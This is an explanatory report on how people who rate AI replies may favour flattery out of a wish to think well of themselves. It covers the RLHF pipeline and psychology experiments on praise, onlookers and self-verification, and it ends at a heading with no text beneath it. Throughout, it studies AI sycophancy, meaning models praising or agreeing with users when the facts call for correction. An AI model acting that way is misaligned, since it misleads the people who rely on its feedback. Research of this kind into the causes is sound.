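# How raters' wish to think well of themselves biases human preference data toward flattery

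## Preference ratings and the motives of the people who give them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT get much of their manner from human ratings. Once a language model can follow instructions, its developers show people two or more replies to the same message and record which one each person judges better. They then use these records, called preference data, to train the model to produce more replies like the preferred ones. When a reply is about the person judging it, the judgment may depend on something other than the reply's quality.

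For example, a woman might ask a chatbot for its opinion of a short story she has written about two brothers. The story is weak because the brothers talk exactly alike and the ending depends on a coincidence. The chatbot gives her two replies and asks her to pick the better one. One praises the dialogue as natural and the ending as moving, and says the story is ready for magazines. The other names the two faults and suggests how to fix them. Her choice is recorded as preference data.

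### From a click to a trained model

According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raters usually record such choices on a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used an eight-point scale without ties. Consumer products also collect preferences, by showing a user two replies during an ordinary chat or by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single reply. Because a comparison is relative, one reply can win even when both are wrong. In the short-story case, the record contains the writer's message, the two replies and which one she chose, but not why she chose it.

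The developers then fit a reward model to the records. This is usually also a language model, modified to take a message and a reply and output a single number. For each recorded pair, training compares the two replies' scores and adjusts the model to raise the winner's score and lower the loser's (the standard formula for this is the Bradley-Terry model). Over thousands of pairs, the reward model learns whatever features tend to go with winning. These ideally include correctness and clarity, but they also include praise if enough writers choose replies that praise them. The finished reward model can score replies that no human has rated.

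That ability makes the last step possible. The assistant generates replies to new messages, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty usually keeps the assistant from changing too much.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) established the basic method with OpenAI's InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine outputs for each prompt. Using some 33,000 prompts, they trained a reward model on the pairs implied by those rankings, then trained GPT-3 to score well on the reward model. Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train the assistant on the pairs directly, and many labels now come from other AI models. Lambert estimates that an AI label costs less than a cent,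 while a human one costs a dollar or even more than ten. Companies still use human labels despite the price difference and treat them as a competitive advantage.

A single rating is weak evidence of what the rater prefers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants picked the answer they would prefer to receive and later saw some of the same comparisons again. They made the same choice in 68% of 75 repeats. The figure was about 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and about 59% when they had called it slightly better. A motive can therefore matter by making raters slightly more likely to pick one answer when the choice is close, and a reward model trained on many thousands of such choices could learn that bias.

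### Who does the rating

The woman with the short story is an author-rater, meaning that she wrote the prompt and the reply is about her work. A lot of preference data comes from people who rate replies to prompts that someone else wrote.

Most of the prompts in Ouyang and colleagues' dataset came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors ranked the replies. The contractors were therefore mostly third-party raters, people who did not write the prompt and are not affected by the reply. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) likewise had 25 recruited people rate each reply to open-ended prompts that the researchers had supplied. A third-party rater of the boat story has no stake in whether the dialogue is good.

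Instructions can lead an onlooker to imagine being the user. For borderline cases in their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to ask themselves "which output would you rather receive" from an assistant helping with the task. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) went further by having its six annotators read a description of a persona and judge which of two answers to a coding prompt served that persona better, with explicit instructions not to judge correctness. A rater who imagines having written the boat story may also imagine the sting of the criticism, but we can't assume without evidence that imagined sting works like real sting.

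The raters could also be experts, such as a fiction editor for the short story. Because experts are expensive, projects may use them to set the standard and leave most of the labeling to others. For the dataset behind *HPSv3* (2025), a model that scores images by how much people are likely to prefer them, 20 professional artists judged 600 pairs. Would-be annotators had to give the right answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set before they could start.

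The same person can write a prompt and rate the replies. The 3,603 annotators of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), who lived in five countries, first rated replies to preset prompts, then wrote their own prompts and rated the replies to those. They were told to go by personal opinion alone. Lambert lists as an open question, inspired by the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, whether the person who writes the prompt should also label the replies, given the risk of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter users when it ought to correct them. Having one person do both is practical in a conversation of several turns, because somebody has to choose a reply before the next message can follow, and the person typing is the obvious candidate.

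The worry about author-raters' self-image applies when they ask for feedback on drafts or advice about quarrels, or argue over beliefs. Writing the prompt does not by itself put their self-image at stake, since they may only want a pasta recipe. Requests to generate new text made up nearly 46% of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for their reward model, and most of those probably gave the model nothing of the user's to judge.

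### Three motives and one short story

In *Quantifying self-motives*, Gregg, Hepper and Sedikides (2011) define three main motives that may shape what people want from feedback about themselves. Self-enhancement is the desire to see oneself positively. Self-verification is the desire to confirm one's existing view of oneself, even an unflattering one, because a settled self-view makes the social world more predictable. Self-assessment is the desire to know the truth about oneself, pleasant or not.

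Applied to the boat story, the motives predict these choices:

| Motive | Author thinks well of her writing | Author thinks poorly of her writing |
|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | Praising reply | Praising reply |
| Self-verification | Praising reply | Critical reply |
| Self-assessment | Critical reply | Critical reply |

When a confident author prefers feedback that praises her work, she may want to feel good (self-enhancement) or to hear what she already believes about herself (self-verification). Her choice is the same either way. Kwang and Swann (2010) organize their literature review, *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, around this problem. Only studies that include people with negative self-views can separate the two motives. In those studies, self-enhancement appears as a general preference for praise, and self-verification as a difference in that preference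 between people who think well of themselves and people who don't.

The self-view that a researcher measures has to be about the same thing as the feedback. A woman can have high self-esteem and still think her fiction is bad, so a general self-esteem questionnaire is a poor guide to how she will take a comment on her dialogue. The researcher would need to ask what she thinks of her writing.

Most people think fairly well of themselves, so the wish for enhancing feedback and the wish for confirming feedback are correlated in ordinary data. Among 426 students, Gregg and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.37 between the two, compared with 0.02 between the wish for enhancing feedback and the wish for the truth. García-Arch, Sabio-Albert and Fuentemilla (2025) faced the same overlap in *Selective Integration of Social Feedback Promotes a Stable and Positively Biased Self-Concept*, which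 reports experiments on how people revise their self-descriptions. Participants rated themselves on a list of traits, saw what they took to be other people's ratings of them, and then rated themselves again. When the researchers separated the effect of positive feedback from that of feedback that fitted the person's existing self-view, fit had a strong effect and positivity a moderate one. This result concerns what people come to believe about themselves, but raters can also enjoy compliments they don't believe.

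Researchers disagree about which motive is strongest. Sedikides (1993), in *Assessment, enhancement, and verification determinants of the self-evaluation process*, had people choose questions to ask themselves about their own traits and concluded that self-enhancement was the strongest motive, followed by self-verification. Kwang and Swann object that five of the article's six studies didn't measure what participants thought of themselves beforehand, and that in the sixth the two effects were about the same size (0.50 and 0.46 on a correlation scale). The objection seems fair. Self-enhancement is still a real motive, but these studies don't show that it is stronger than the others.

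The right-hand column of the table is also ambiguous, because a self-doubting author who picks the critical reply may want the truth or may want her low opinion confirmed. A good story that she wrongly thinks is bad would separate the two motives. Self-assessment would favor the reply that praises the story, because that reply is accurate, while self-verification would still favor the critical one. Timing may also matter, since raters often label preferences quickly. *The Saboteur Within* (Ashokkumar and Swann, 2020) describes experiments in which people with negative self-views chose the favorable evaluator when they had to decide quickly and the unfavorable one only when they had time to think.

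People sometimes prefer accuracy to flattery. Earlier experiments that Gregg and colleagues review found that people prefer accurate feedback before a decision and positive feedback after it. They also want accuracy about traits they can change and good news about traits they can't. The same woman might therefore choose the critical reply while she still has time to revise her story, and the praising one after she has sent it off. Praise also has to be believable. Alicke and Sedikides (2009) describe self-enhancement as a pull toward the most favorable light that is still credible to oneself and others, so she would probably not choose a reply that compared her boat story to Chekhov.

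### Flattery, agreement and kindness

The praising reply is flattery because the story is weak. Flattery is praise or endorsement that the facts do not warrant, so the same words about a good story would be accurate. Likewise, agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) make the same distinction in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They measure how far a reply endorses the user's stance, whether or not it is correct, but count the endorsement as sycophantic only when the stance is false. The informative comparisons are therefore mixed pairs, in which one reply endorses the user's mistaken view and the other corrects it.

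Shapira and colleagues' definition of sycophancy suits the confident author, who believes her story is ready, but fits the self-doubting author badly. She thinks her story is poor, so a reply that praises it disagrees with her, and a measure of agreement would not flag it. Shapira and colleagues note that other researchers use the word more broadly, to include praise that exceeds what the content merits. This report needs the broader sense because a reply can flatter someone without agreeing with her when self-enhancement and self-verification conflict.

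Warmth is different from flattery. Lambert gives two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one opens with "You'll be fine" and tells the user to stop overthinking. The warm one acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run and some rest. Only the blunt reply promises a good outcome, and it does so without support. Politeness is also distinct from flattery. Ouyang and colleagues' instructions for final evaluations listed kindness and respect under harmlessness and accuracy under truthfulness, as separate things to check. The critical reply to the boat story could be gracious or curt without changing its diagnosis. If it is curt and the writer rejects it, she may be reacting only to the rudeness.

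A writer may also reject criticism because she honestly believes it is mistaken, without any wish to protect her self-image. She knows what she meant by every line, so she may hear two distinct voices in dialogue where a stranger hears one. Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, faced a similar problem when 270 people rated themselves and the average person on a list of traits. People know more about themselves than about strangers, so they can reasonably rate strangers more cautiously, which justifies part of the gap between the two ratings. Tappin and McKay estimated that part and subtracted it. For nearly everyone, an unjustified gap remained on moral traits such as honesty, and it was larger than the gap for competence or sociability. If this carries over to ratings of AI replies, people asking whether they behaved badly in a quarrel should be more biased judges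 than people asking about a short story, but this is a guess based on trait ratings.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that letting people label replies to their own prompts produces more sycophantic models than using independent labelers. They reason that a rater who sincerely shares the user's misconception will prefer a reply that repeats it, and users are the raters most likely to share their own misconceptions. They also mention that a rater may favor a reply because it feels supportive, without holding the belief. Neither explanation requires the rater's self-image to be at stake, so even solid evidence that users rate sycophantic replies higher would not show whether self-image was the cause.

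Evidence of this bias would need to show that the rater's self-image changes the label, beyond the effects of the replies' tone and the rater's honest beliefs. In the short-story case, the ideal comparison would give the same two replies, matched for warmth, to the writer and to a stranger who thinks exactly as well of the story as she does. If the writer chooses the reply that praises the story more often than the stranger does, her self-image is the most likely reason.

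## Flattery experiments with the person praised and with onlookers

Psychologists were comparing people like the writer and the stranger long before chatbots existed, using a human flatterer instead of an AI. They have one person receive a compliment while another watches, then ask both what they think of the flatterer.

Researchers treat flattery as one form of ingratiation, or doing things to be liked. Roos Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* lists favors, shows of loyalty and smiling among the other forms. Because this research defines flattery by its motive, a compliment can count as flattery even when it is true. For example, a leaflet that praises every reader's taste in clothes will be right about some of them.

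### Targets and bystanders

Jones, Stires and colleagues (1968) used this comparison in *Evaluation of an ingratiator by target persons and bystanders*. As Vonk describes the general method, some participants meet a person who ingratiates himself with them, while a control group either meets someone who doesn't or watches the same behavior directed at someone else.

*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) is a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of results from many studies. It found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people evaluated the ingratiator's performance and a significantly stronger one on how much they liked the ingratiator. The effects varied with how transparent the ingratiation was and whether the person judging was its target or an observer.

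The difference between liking and performance matters for preference data because a rater who picks the "better" reply could be reporting either. Gordon's result suggests that praise will sway the writer with the short story a little if she judges the quality of the feedback, and it should sway her more if she picks the reply she likes. Instructions to go by personal opinion alone, like those in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, probably encourage people to pick the reply they like.

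*Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (Vonk, 2002) reports a series of experiments with college students on why flattery works. The students generally liked their flatterers whether or not they thought the compliments were true, according to *Flattery may get you somewhere with employees*, a summary in the trade magazine ISHN. Vonk's explanation was that flattery feels good even to someone who knows it may not be entirely accurate. *Captatio Benevolentiae*, by Cavazza and Guidetti, cites the same experiments for the finding that observers question a flatterer's sincerity and rate the flatterer less favorably than the person being flattered does.

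So a person can like a flatterer without believing the flattery, but accuracy also affects liking. In *Interpersonal attraction as a function of the accuracy of personal evaluations*, participants marked the words that best described their good and bad traits, then received evaluations from four people who were secretly working with the experimenters. Participants liked the evaluators more when the evaluation was favorable, and also when it was accurate. We can't tell from those two averages whether they would prefer someone who gave a favorable but inaccurate evaluation or someone who gave an unfavorable but accurate one.

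### Flattery that people see through

The writer may well suspect that a chatbot praises everybody's stories. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta studied a similar situation in 2010. Their participants read a department store leaflet that complimented their sense of style. Participants overwhelmingly recognized the leaflet as flattery meant to sell clothes, according to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*.

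In an experiment by Chan and Sengupta at the Hong Kong university HKUST, some participants had only five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store, while others could take as long as they wanted. The hurried group rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity much more favorably (HKUST, 2010). Chan and Sengupta interpret the hurried answers as an implicit attitude, an automatic reaction to the pleasure of being praised. With more time, people notice the store's motive and correct their judgment, which produces a less favorable explicit attitude. They argue that the correction doesn't erase the first reaction and that people go on holding both attitudes.

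In another of their experiments, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. This choice between two options makes the experiment the closest of these studies to a preference label. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back three days later to choose. Chan and Sengupta had predicted this difference because they expected people to have less access to their considered judgment after three days and to rely more on their automatic one.

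The 54% is close to an even split, so people who had just read the leaflet and seen through it may have discounted the flattery almost completely. Raters of AI replies usually choose right after reading, as this group did, but they also tend to work quickly, like the five-second group, which favored the store much more. Raters who slow down and consider that the AI praises everyone might correct for most of the flattery, while those who click through a queue of comparisons might not.

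The three-day delay alone made flattery more effective in this experiment, since participants learned nothing in that time about whether the leaflet had been right about their clothes. Collecting ratings later is therefore unlikely to favor accuracy unless raters get new information in the meantime.

When participants read that the store had a narrow range of clothes and high prices, their considered opinion of it fell but their quick, automatic opinion didn't. Scientific American reports that the quick ratings predicted people's stated likelihood of buying from the store better than the considered ones did. HKUST describes a study of 55 students in which Chan and Sengupta measured both kinds of response and asked about attitudes and purchasing intentions again after three days.

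### Why people like their flatterers

Several things could explain why a person warms to someone who praises her. The praise may put her in a good mood, which makes her kinder about everything. She may be too distracted by the compliment to examine it. Or she may want it to be true, which is the self-enhancement explanation. Only the last explanation directly supports the idea that self-image biases preference data.

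Distraction may explain part of the effect, since having time to think reduced it. But Chan and Sengupta's participants saw the sales motive and still reacted warmly, so distraction can't be the whole explanation.

A good mood also doesn't fully explain why flattery works. A leaflet's effect on the choice of coupon was largest three days later, when any cheer it produced had presumably worn off. Matovic and Forgas, in *Mood effects on ingratiation*, found that people in a mildly negative mood were more willing to accept realistic ingratiation. If flattery worked simply because cheerful people are generous, cheerful people should have been more receptive.

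The best evidence for self-enhancement comes from Chan and Sengupta, who changed how participants felt about themselves before showing them the leaflet. Some participants wrote about a trait they valued in themselves, and others about one they would like to change. Flattery then had a weaker effect on the first group's quick ratings and a stronger effect on the second group's. Writing about a valued trait seems to have satisfied people's wish to think well of themselves, so they needed the store's compliments less. But writing about a fault probably also lowers a person's mood, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of self-enhancement from that of mood.

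A reader who sincerely believes she dresses well might rate the leaflet highly because she thinks it is correct. The writing task helps address this possibility, because writing about a valued trait shouldn't change what she believes about her clothes, yet it weakened the effect of the flattery.

People may also be returning a kindness. Reviewing earlier research in *Too Naïve to Lead*, Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023) note that people find it hard not to like someone who thinks highly of them, and that flattery can leave them feeling indebted. This would make targets judge the flatterer more kindly than observers do, even if nobody's self-image were involved. It explains the leaflet less well, because the store had never met its readers and complimented all of them alike.

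### What onlookers bring to the judgment

If the person praised is biased, onlookers seem like the obvious corrective, because they get none of the pleasure of being praised and are quick to look for a motive. Vonk notes that they recognize flattery very easily when a person of lower status flatters someone of higher status, because the flatterer clearly depends on the other person.

Rogers and colleagues examined what onlookers think of a leader who rewards a flatterer, in seven main studies and six supplementary ones with 4,612 participants in total. In one scenario, reproduced in *Supplemental Materials for Too Naïve to Lead*, an employee fawns over someone at work and then asks that person for an introduction to a hiring manager. The researchers varied details such as whether the person granted the request and whether it came from a flatterer or a nephew. Observers often concluded that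 leaders who granted favors to flatterers had naively fallen for the flattery. They judged those leaders less competent and the organization less fair. The effect on perceived warmth was mixed, and leaders whom the observer didn't know could seem warmer for granting the favor.

These participants were judging the leader, and the request for a favor made the flatterer's motive obvious. A chatbot that praises a short story doesn't ask the writer for a favor. A stranger comparing two replies to that story may therefore be less suspicious of the praise than an employee watching a colleague flatter the boss.

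Onlookers can also react negatively to praise of someone else, even when it seems sincere. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta (2013) ran four experiments in which participants witnessed a salesperson compliment another customer's dress sense. The compliment seemed sincere, for instance because it came after the purchase, when the salesperson had nothing left to gain. Given time to think, observers judged the salesperson favorably. Their quick reactions were negative, and more so when the flattered customer resembled them, as HKUST (2016) reports. Chan and Sengupta attribute this to envy, which people feel more strongly toward those similar to them. In their quick reactions, observers also disliked the flattered customer. In the last experiment, participants who had watched the flattery were more willing to buy a stylish, expensive pair of jeans over a plainer, cheaper pair, especially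 after a delay, apparently to feel more fashionable themselves.

A third-party rater could therefore mark down praise that a good story has earned. The risk is probably greatest for hurried raters who write fiction themselves, because they have more reason to envy the writer than someone with no literary ambitions does. They are also among the people best qualified to judge a story. Participants in these experiments did not rate feedback for strangers on the internet, so it is a guess whether envy would affect those ratings.

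A gap between targets' and observers' ratings doesn't by itself show which group is biased. The targets may be too generous, the observers too harsh, or both. Including a version without flattery helps, because researchers can then compare each group's reaction with its own baseline. Cavazza and Guidetti included one when they tested praise in political speeches. In their first experiment, 63 Italian university students read a passage of about 250 words by a fictitious candidate for student representative. For some, the candidate added a sentence about having always valued the students of the participants' own department. For others, the same sentence praised the philosophy department instead, and a control group read no praise. Students whose own department was praised rated the candidate higher than the control group did. Ratings from students who read praise of the philosophy department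 fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group's.

The second experiment had more participants and more distant groups, and the candidate addressed either university students or farmers. This time flattery improved the candidate's ratings among observers as well as among the flattered. Cavazza and Guidetti suggest that observers see a person who speaks well of others as kind. Praise for a whole audience is less personal than praise for one woman's dialogue, so it may irritate observers less and provoke less envy. Still, the result suggests that onlookers don't always resist flattery. A stranger might prefer the reply that praises the weak story because it seems nicer.

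### Praise from a computer

All of these flatterers were people, or a store run by people. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested whether a computer could do the same. Their 41 participants played a guessing game with a computer. *コンピュータのメッセージがユーザーの気分と行為選択に及ぼす効果*, a Japanese paper on how computer messages affect users' moods and choices, says that the participant thought of an animal and the computer tried to identify it with yes-or-no questions. The computer gave one of three kinds of feedback: sincere praise, generic comments, or flattery that participants knew was unrelated to their performance.

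The flattered participants felt better than those who received generic comments, and thought more highly of both the interaction and the computer. They also rated their own performance higher, even though they knew that the praise contained no information about it. People who received sincere praise responded similarly, but with 41 people divided among three groups, the experiment was too small to establish that flattery and sincere praise work equally well.

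Later results are mixed. Lee (2008) had people play a trivia game with a computer that they knew could be wrong, and added praise to the factual feedback for some of them. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* (Qu, Ling and colleagues, 2015) reports that the flattery improved both their overall impression of the computer and their evaluation of its performance. The Japanese paper reports a less favorable result from two experiments, including one in which 60 participants played a guessing game like Fogg and Nass's. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants did not think very highly of the flattering computer, although it made them calmer. They did find a critical computer less likable than the others. That may be enough to bias preference data, because a mixed pair sets praise against criticism. An author-rater who doesn't care for compliments but dislikes being criticized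 would still choose the flattering reply.

Johnson, Gardner and Wiles found that only participants with a lot of computer experience reacted to a computer's flattery as people react to a person's, as *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* (Johnson and Gardner, 2005) reports. These participants felt better, judged the computer's performance more favorably and tended to believe that it was telling the truth. In an informal survey, most computer users expected the opposite, that experienced users would be less likely to treat computers like people.

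Johnson and Gardner then ran another experiment, on teamwork, with 60 students. They found no significant effects in the group as a whole. They found several among the 28 experienced users, but these users rated the computer's information lower when it was their teammate than when they worked alone or in a team of people. Experience seems to have made people respond to the computer more socially, but not always more favorably. The subgroups were small, and a student who was experienced with computers in 2005 is a poor model for someone who talks to a chatbot every day. Still, the findings make it unsafe to assume that praise won't affect regular AI users.

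People can also learn to value praise that depends on what they did. In *Sincere praise and flattery*, Fujiwara, Ishibashi and colleagues (2023) scanned the brains of 34 students who searched for a letter on a screen and then got feedback from colored cartoon faces. One face adjusted its praise to the student's speed, so that a slow correct answer earned "Excellent! But slow". Another gave every correct answer the same "Excellent! Nice". Activity in the right nucleus accumbens, a region associated with reward, was higher for the face whose praise depended on performance. However, the students had 90 practice trials to learn which face was which, and a rater who sees two unlabeled replies once gets no such training. The result also doesn't show that people prefer criticism, because even the slow students were told they were excellent.

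### Predictions for people who rate AI replies

If these findings carry over, raters who wrote the text under review should choose a flattering reply over a critical one more often than third-party raters do. The size of the difference is hard to predict because most of these experiments compared praise with neutral feedback or none. Few made anyone choose between praise and a useful list of faults, which a writer who is still revising may well want. Experiments with current chatbots come closer to that writer's situation.

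Recognizing the flattery should weaken its effect but not always remove it. The writer may know that the chatbot praises everyone and still enjoy being told that her ending is moving. The effect should be stronger when she rates quickly, as it was in the five-second condition. It might almost disappear when she takes her time, as the immediate coupon choices suggest.

A rater who is also the author may also like the flattering reply better without thinking it more accurate. The students in Vonk's study liked people whose compliments they doubted, and Gordon found a stronger effect on liking than on evaluations of performance. If developers asked raters separately which reply they liked and which was more accurate, her bias should be larger on the first question. Some bias might remain on the second, since the experienced users in the experiment by Johnson, Gardner and Wiles tended to believe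 the computer that flattered them.

Chan and Sengupta's writing exercise could be used to test whether self-image is the cause. Before comparing the replies, some author-raters would write a few lines about a trait they value in themselves, and others would write about something neutral. If the writer prefers praise because she wants to think well of herself, writing about the valued trait should make her more willing to choose the critical reply. If she prefers praise because she honestly believes that her two brothers sound different, the exercise should have no effect.

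## Self-verification experiments with people who think poorly of themselves

Most people in the flattery experiments probably thought fairly well of themselves, since Kwang and Swann estimate that about 70% of an unselected sample will have positive self-views. Praise confirms what such people already believe, so their reactions can't show whether they wanted praise or confirmation. The critical test is how people like the self-doubting writer react, because for them the two conflict.

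Researchers can easily recruit the wrong people for this test. *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire* (Swann, Griffin and colleagues, 1987) points out that most college students have fairly high self-esteem. A researcher who splits a class down the middle will therefore put some confident students in the "low self-esteem" group. Those students may reject criticism because it contradicts their good opinion of themselves, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that people with low self-esteem want praise.

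### Enjoying praise without believing it

To avoid this problem, Swann and colleagues recruited students who had scored in the top or bottom fifth of a large group on a questionnaire about social confidence. They tested 106 and dropped five who were suspicious of the procedure. Each student read aloud from Desmond Morris's *The Naked Ape* in front of a soundproof one-way mirror while an evaluator supposedly watched from the other side. Five minutes later the experimenter brought in a handwritten evaluation, which the researchers had prepared in advance. One version described the student as socially self-confident and at ease with strangers, and the other gave the opposite description.

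The students then judged the evaluation's accuracy, filled in a mood checklist and said how much they liked the evaluator. These were the average scores:

| Measure | Confident students, favorable evaluation | Confident students, unfavorable evaluation | Self-doubting students, favorable evaluation | Self-doubting students, unfavorable evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (5 to 45) | 32.5 | 10.5 | 20.6 | 29.2 |
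| Mood (0 to 89, higher is better) | 67.1 | 55.1 | 59.9 | 52.0 |
| Liking for the evaluator (2 to 18) | 12.9 | 7.0 | 12.9 | 10.1 |

Self-doubting students thought the unfavorable evaluation was more accurate, but the favorable one left them in a better mood. Both groups liked the evaluator who praised them more than the one who criticized them, but the difference was about half as large among the self-doubting students. *Self-Consistency, self-enhancement, and accuracy in reactions to feedback* describes a later experiment in which 172 people received good or bad feedback on an anagram test. The results generally supported a similar split between feelings and judgments of accuracy.

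The order of the questions also mattered. When students reported their mood first, those who had received praise scored about 15 points higher on mood than those who had received criticism. When they judged accuracy first, the difference was only 5 points. The difference in liking also shrank, from 5.6 points to 2.2, while judgments of accuracy were the same in either order. Thinking about accuracy may have dampened the students' feelings, or the feelings may have faded in the meantime. Developers collecting preference data could try asking raters which reply is more accurate before asking which they prefer.

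The self-doubting students averaged 46 on the confidence questionnaire, just below the scale's midpoint of 48, so they did not think very badly of themselves. Two observers who watched the readings rated the confident students as more sociable and self-assured, so the unfavorable evaluation was probably closer to the truth for the self-doubting ones. These students may have called it accurate because they wanted their view of themselves confirmed, or because they were judging themselves honestly.

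Praise can also unsettle people who doubt themselves. Ashokkumar and Swann describe a 2013 experiment by Ayduk and colleagues that measured blood pressure, facial expressions and posture. People with negative self-views showed signs of feeling threatened by positive feedback. A self-doubting writer might therefore feel both pleased and uneasy when a chatbot praises her story, and a mood checklist may not capture both reactions.

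### First reactions and second thoughts

A preference label records a choice, unlike a mood score or an accuracy score. Ashokkumar and Swann describe a 1992 study in which people talked into a tape recorder while choosing whether to meet someone who had evaluated them favorably or someone who had evaluated them unfavorably. Even people with negative self-views liked the favorable evaluation at first, but then they began to doubt it. One said that it "sounds good" but that the other evaluator "seems to know more about me." They tended to choose the unfavorable evaluator, though there must have been many exceptions. For a study of 81 people from the same article, Kwang and Swann calculate small effects for both motives, 0.14 for self-enhancement and 0.13 for self-verification on a correlation scale.

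In 1990, Swann, Hixon and colleagues tested whether those second thoughts require spare time and attention. When rushed, even people who thought poorly of themselves chose the favorable evaluator. The result was similar when people weren't rushed but had to rehearse a phone number while they chose. Ashokkumar and Swann explain that people recognize praise almost immediately, but have to compare it with what they believe about themselves before they notice that it doesn't fit. These experiments were small, and the one that Kwang and Swann include in their review had 51 participants.

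Haste also made flattery more effective in Chan and Sengupta's leaflet experiments, but there the extra time let people notice the store's motive. Extra time with an evaluation lets people notice when it conflicts with their view of themselves. Giving raters more time should therefore make those who doubt their own writing more likely to choose the critical reply. It may not change the choice of confident writers, who already agree with the praise, unless they also consider that the chatbot praises everyone.

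### Choosing which profile to read

*Self-Verification in Clinical Depression* (Giesler, Josephs and Swann, 1996) compared 28 people with clinical depression, 25 with low self-esteem but no depression, and 20 with high self-esteem. Participants completed questionnaires and believed that two graduate students were each using the answers to write a personality profile of them. They were told that, because of a scheduling error, they could read only one profile in full, so they chose after reading a short summary of each. Everyone saw the same two summaries, one describing a happy, well-adjusted person and the other an unhappy person who was uncomfortable around others. Participants could take as long as they liked.

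Among the depressed participants, 82% chose the unfavorable profile, compared with 64% of those with low self-esteem and 25% of those with high self-esteem. The difference between the depressed and low self-esteem groups was not quite statistically significant.

Participants tended to choose the summary they thought was more accurate. The depressed group rated the unfavorable summary 7.9 out of 11 for accuracy and the favorable one 5.7, while the high self-esteem group rated them 2.5 and 9.7. In the low self-esteem group, eleven people thought the unfavorable summary was more accurate, and all of them chose it. Another eleven thought the favorable summary was more accurate, and eight of them chose it. Low self-esteem alone therefore doesn't make people choose criticism. A writer who thinks her story is poor might still reject a reply that criticizes its dialogue, if she thinks dialogue is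 the one thing she does well.

Depressed participants still showed some wish for good news. Before the main choice, all participants ranked five traits by how much they wanted feedback on each. The trait they considered their best came first for 36% of the depressed participants, compared with 48% of the low self-esteem group and 58% of the high self-esteem group. Random ranking would give 20%.

A person may choose to read an unfavorable profile out of curiosity. Even participants with high self-esteem rated their desire to read it at 8.4 out of 11, compared with 9.4 for the favorable one. A rater comparing two replies has already read both, so curiosity gives her no reason to pick the critical one. The percentages may therefore overstate how often self-doubting people would choose criticism from a chatbot.

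Giesler and colleagues use the perceived accuracy of a summary to measure how well it confirms a person's self-view. But these participants, like the self-doubting writer who picks the critical reply, may simply have wanted the truth. The remedy could depend on which motive is at work. Good evidence that her story works should lead a self-doubting writer to choose the reply that praises it if she wants the truth, but should have less effect if she wants her self-view confirmed.

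### How the two motives compare

The main evidence that self-enhancement is stronger than self-verification comes from experiments by Sedikides in which participants chose questions to ask themselves. They chose more revealing questions about positive traits central to their self-image than about central negative ones. For instance, someone who considers herself kind but impatient would examine her kindness more searchingly than her impatience. Participants were to ask themselves these questions in private, as *Mnemic Neglect* (2016) explains, so a wish to impress other people is unlikely to account for their choices.

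This finding suggests that bias could enter preference data before anyone rates a reply, because author-raters also write the prompts. A writer might ask a chatbot what works in her dialogue instead of asking whether her characters sound alike. Both replies would then mostly discuss the story's strengths, so she would have no critical reply to choose.

Kwang and Swann combined studies that measured both motives and sorted them by the kind of response. The table gives the strength of each motive on a correlation scale.

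| Response | Self-enhancement | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions to feedback | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Judgments about feedback, such as its accuracy or cause | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Choosing between kinds of feedback | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Rating how much they want each kind of feedback | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The first two rows broadly agree with the 1987 experiment, but the result for accuracy ratings alone is less clear. The averages were almost equal, at 0.31 for self-enhancement and 0.33 for self-verification, and Kwang and Swann's statistical test slightly favored self-enhancement. Asking raters to judge accuracy may therefore reduce the appeal of praise without removing it.

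The last two rows suggest that how developers collect preferences could affect the bias toward flattery. Picking one of two replies resembles choosing between kinds of feedback, while giving a single reply a thumbs-up is closer to rating feedback. If the pattern carries over, thumbs-up data should favor flattery more than side-by-side comparisons do.

However, the difference between choices and ratings could partly be a difference between laboratories. Swann coauthored five of the six studies of feedback choice, and the sixth, by Sedikides, was the only one in which self-enhancement was stronger. Eight studies used ratings. The three from Swann's group, with 51, 21 and 10 participants, showed no general preference for praise. The other five, with 76 to 104 participants each, all showed that preference, with effects from 0.32 to 0.90. Those five also found self-verification effects of 0.18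 to 0.31, so the motive doesn't appear only in Swann's experiments.

Kwang and Swann also conclude that self-verification is stronger than self-enhancement across all studies of feedback seeking, with effects of 0.25 and 0.22. That difference is too small to be convincing. Their margin of error is very narrow because they mistakenly used the number of participants rather than the number of studies to calculate it. Using the 19 studies instead gives a margin of about 0.11 in either direction, much larger than the difference. The stronger effect of self-enhancement on emotions remains after the same correction.

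Fear of rejection can also affect which motive is stronger. Kwang and Swann found that self-enhancement was much stronger than self-verification in relationships where criticism might signal a breakup, such as dating, with effects of 0.31 and 0.08. In more secure relationships, self-verification was stronger, at 0.19 compared with 0.05. A chatbot can't leave its user, so a self-doubting writer may feel safe choosing its criticism, though she might still experience a curt reply as a rejection. Researchers could test this by giving self-doubting writers the same criticism in a warm version and a cold one.

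### Separating positive feedback from feedback that fits

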